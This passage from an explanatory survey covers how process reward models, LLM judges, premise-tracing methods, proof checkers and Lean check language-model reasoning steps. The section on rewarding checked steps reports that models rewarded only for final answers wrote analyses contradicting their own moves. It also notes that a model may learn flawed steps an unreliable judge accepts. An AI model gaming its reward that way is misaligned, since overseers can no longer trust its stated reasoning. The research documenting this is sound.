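Neither category quite matches the failures in the pens examples. Song and colleagues define circular logic as a kind of redundancy in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step, which is closer to a looping chain than to begging the question. An invented premise is a claim the chain adds, so it doesn't fit the missing-prerequisite category, which covers conditions the chain leaves out. The 63.3 is also uncertain, because it is DeepSeek-R1's score on a sample with only about 48 problems of that type. GPT-4o scored 62.5 on the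 full set.

The process reward models were still useful for choosing between answers. Given eight solutions to each problem, seven of these models picked a correct one 73% to 75% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a majority vote. But how often they picked correct answers had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, yet picked correct answers slightly more often than a model that scored 65.5. Seven models with such similar success rates aren't enough to firmly establish that there is no relation, but a checker can clearly be good at picking answers and still be bad at finding faulty steps.

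Later training methods have brought modest gains. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that further training on 12,000 pairs of examples raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen checker from 55.0 to 59.3 on circular logic, from 57.7 to 59.0 on missing prerequisites, and from 65.5 to 67.0 overall. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that replacing the automatic labels based on repeated attempts with a different kind raised the overall PRMBench score by about 22%. Much stronger general models have appeared since the original test, so the scores of these small checkers don't show the limit of what is possible now.

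Inserted errors may also be easier to find than errors a model makes on its own. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole chains for grade-school problems, it labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in chains with inserted errors, but only 53.8% in chains with a model's own errors.

### Naming the premises first

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched proofs for phrases such as "well known", a method that misses any assumption made without such a phrase. Mukherjee and colleagues instead have a language model identify the earlier statements that each step relies on. The model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those statements alone. A program then traces these dependencies and marks every valid step that depends on a faulty one.

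Here is how this would work on the chain that invents a price for the shortened pens problem:

| Step | Relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The notebook costs 2 dollars. | Nothing | Unsupported |
| 2. The pens cost 20 − 2 = 18 dollars. | The total paid; step 1 | Valid, with a faulty premise |
| 3. Maya bought 18 ÷ 3 = 6 pens. | The price of a pen; step 2 | Valid, with a faulty premise |

Someone reading the whole chain may let the price pass, but the table shows that it has nothing to rely on.

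The circular chain takes more work, because its starting assumption is inside a subordinate clause ("because 5 pens come to 15 dollars"). Written out in full, it looks like this:

| Step | Relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya bought 5 pens. | Nothing | Unsupported |
| 2. The 5 pens cost 15 dollars. | The price of a pen; step 1 | Valid, with a faulty premise |
| 3. The notebook costs 20 − 15 = 5 dollars. | The total paid; step 2 | Valid, with a faulty premise |
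| 4. The pens cost 20 − 5 = 15 dollars. | The total paid; step 3 | Valid, with a faulty premise |
| 5. Maya bought 15 ÷ 3 = 5 pens. | The price of a pen; step 4 | Valid, with a faulty premise |

The method flags both step 1 and the invented price as unsupported. Steps 1 and 5 make the same claim, and merging them also shows that the reasoning is circular.

Splitting the chain by sentence could hide the problem. The original first sentence contains the notebook's price, the 5 pens and both calculations. The calculations are correct, so the checker could miss that nothing in the question gives the number 5.

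Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises alone improved accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. These are the percentages of steps that two models labelled correctly in grade-school chains with wrong answers:

| Model and method | Correct steps | Steps with an error of their own | Valid steps with a faulty premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
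| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest gain was on valid steps with faulty premises, which the program finds by following the links. False alarms on correct steps also increased, most of all for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on fully correct grade-school chains fell from 91.9% to 65.4%. The two methods also differ in how they judge steps, since the whole-chain method uses a single verdict while the other checks arithmetic and logic separately. Some of the gain may come from asking narrower questions.

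The larger models found over 90% of the premises in grade-school problems. Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missed premise worse than an extra one, since a step can't be verified without all its premises. But if an extra premise is faulty, the program will mark a good step as depending on an error.

### How often judges agree with people

The labels in that experiment came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and two of the researchers reviewed 71 of them. They disagreed with the labels about the premises in 4 cases and about the errors in 5, so agreement was 94% and 93%. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement about errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If the reviewers saw the model's labels before deciding, that may also have made them agree more often.

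How often a model's judgments match people's depends heavily on the task. In studies described earlier, GPT-4o agreed with people 71% of the time when classifying faulty premises in puzzle solutions, while experts accepted about 98% of GPT-5's grades for responses to incomplete questions.

A judge can also have high overall accuracy and still be poor at finding errors, because most steps in most chains are correct. PRMBench solutions have 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are faulty, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 84% of the time. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, came close to doing this. It accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones, which also gives an overall accuracy of about 84%. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and caught 58.2% of the faulty ones. Anyone relying on a judge to find errors therefore needs to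 know its accuracy on faulty steps.

### Rewarding checked steps in training

A model trained to satisfy an unreliable judge may learn to write flawed steps that the judge accepts. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by rewarding only claims that a program can verify. They call the method verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess.

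They first trained models to write their analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model writes whether the move captures a piece, how likely it is to win and how the game might continue. A program finds these claims by their position in the text and compares them with the rules and with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The total reward is

> R = format + accuracy + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

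where each r is the score for one kind of claim, the w's are weights that add up to 1, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts compared with the chosen move. The weights change during training to favour the claims that the model gets wrong most often. Before a minimum weight is applied, each is proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), where μ is the model's recent average score on that kind of claim and T controls how strongly the weights differ. With T = 0.5, a claim with an average of 0.9 and another with an average of 0.4 would get weights of about 27% and 73%.

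| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rates | Chosen move matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| then rewarded for the move only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| then rewarded for claims too | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| then rewarded for the move only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
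| then rewarded for claims too | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model chose a move that contradicted its own win rates. Rewarding the claims as well fixed most of this without reducing accuracy.

On GSM8K, both kinds of reward brought a small Qwen model to about 76% accuracy. With answer-only reward, the final answer matched the conclusion of the chain in 62.1% of cases, down from 82.1% before. With checked claims, it matched in 88.9%, and the share of correct calculations rose from 63.8% to 90.5%. (The abstract describes answer-only training as degrading the arithmetic too, but the table shows a slight rise, to 65.8%.)

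The chess result is compatible with the studies in which rewarding only the final answer made reasoning sounder. That effect depends on unsound steps leading to more wrong answers, but in chess, stating a wrong win rate does not reduce the model's reward as long as the move is good.

A program can reward only the properties it checks. "20 − 2 = 18" is a correct calculation whether or not the question gives the 2, so checking the arithmetic would not discourage a model from inventing that number. The program would also have to check that each number comes from the question or an earlier step.

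### Proof checkers

A proof checker applies a test like this to every statement. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a logical language small enough to fit in a prompt. The checker keeps a list called the assumption base, which contains the premises, any temporary assumptions in force and everything the proof has derived so far. It rejects any step that applies a rule to a formula that isn't on the list.

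In such a system, a proof about the shortened pens problem could temporarily assume that the notebook costs 2 dollars and derive that Maya bought 6 pens. When the assumption ends, the proof keeps only the conditional result that if the notebook costs 2 dollars, Maya bought 6 pens. The models in earlier examples dropped the "if", which the system doesn't allow.

The checker caught an error in one of GPT-5's proofs, which was meant to derive "A and C" from four premises, including "not C, or A". The proof split that premise into its two cases to get A. The case where A holds needs no further proof. But in the case where C is false, GPT-5 used A without deriving it, and the checker reported that A wasn't in the assumption base. A does follow from the four premises by a different argument, but GPT-5's proof didn't support it. The checker could flag the error without classifying it as an invented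 premise or a circular argument.

Strict checking also rejects proofs for trivial reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained one proof correctly in English, but its formal version failed because it grouped three joined statements as (p and q) and r, where the language required p and (q and r). Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a more lenient checker that repairs small mistakes in syntax and in the use of rules. On 400 fairly easy problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60% to 94%, and the scores of all 24 models by an average of 19 points. A strict score can therefore depend more on how well a model knows the notation than on how well it reasons.

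The same project tested language models as judges, with the mechanical checker's verdict as the standard. Each model read 300 short proofs, half of them faulty, and had to identify the first error in each faulty one:

| Model | Right verdict and right error | Right verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 94% |
| o3 | 82% | 92% |
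| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 46% |

The best models were already reliable judges of short proofs in simple logic, and newer ones are probably better. But GPT-4o did no better than guessing when it was asked only to accept or reject a proof. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so a bad judge can be too strict as well as too lenient.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. When shown their claims separately, ChatGPT and GPT-4 likewise rejected false ones they had made to defend a wrong answer. Both results support checking each step separately, even when the model that wrote the steps also checks them.

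### What a Lean proof settles

Lean does the same kind of check on research mathematics. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. A single counterexample, called an exotic sphere, disproves it, and the main result, that such a sphere exists, is proved in Lean.

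Lean's core program accepts a statement only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. If the model had invented a lemma, it would have had to prove it or openly declare it as an axiom. This rules out the failures that referees found in First Proof, where solutions credited a crucial claim to a paper that didn't contain it. A Lean proof also can't use the theorem being proved. A mathematician who wants to know whether an exotic sphere exists doesn't have to trust the model or follow the argument.

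The Lean proof doesn't cover everything that OpenAI released. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, while the six accompanying papers include a result that there are infinitely many. The papers also reach the disproof by two routes. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the route using monopoles has a Lean proof, but the one using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, doesn't have one yet. Morrison helped develop the mathematics behind the second route and has started a project to formalise it.

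Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) treats this as a separate item, and asks whether the Lean statement expresses the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions. The pens problem shows why this matters. Lean would accept a proof of this statement:

> If 3n + b = 20 and b = 2, then n = 6.

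The theorem is true, but it doesn't answer the shortened question, because the invented price is now one of its conditions. Contradictory conditions are worse, because they allow a valid proof of any conclusion. From "b = 2 and b = 5", for example, it can be proved that Maya bought 100 pens. MAGENTA, which improved answers to competition problems by checking them in Lean, also depends on translating each problem correctly.

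Checking that a statement matches the question is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but the reader also has to check the definitions the statement uses. If the definition of a smooth sphere were wrong, a flawless proof would be about a different object.

Much everyday reasoning has no complete formal version. Lean can't determine whether a pear's density counts as common knowledge, or whether it's reasonable to assume that a shop charged no sales tax. A person could add either assumption as an axiom, but the proof would then depend on that person's judgment.

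Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, combine several checks to catch more kinds of error. Their system links each step to its premises, uses a program called Z3 to test whether the step follows from them, and searches the web for evidence about factual claims. In one example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its chain wrongly gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. Z3 can confirm that the answer follows from that date, but only the web search can show that the telescope was launched in 1990. If sources conflict or the search finds nothing, the system flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user.

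A language model translates the steps into formulas for Z3, so the problem of matching words to formal statements recurs at every step. If the translation adds a premise, Z3 may verify a conclusion that the original chain doesn't support.
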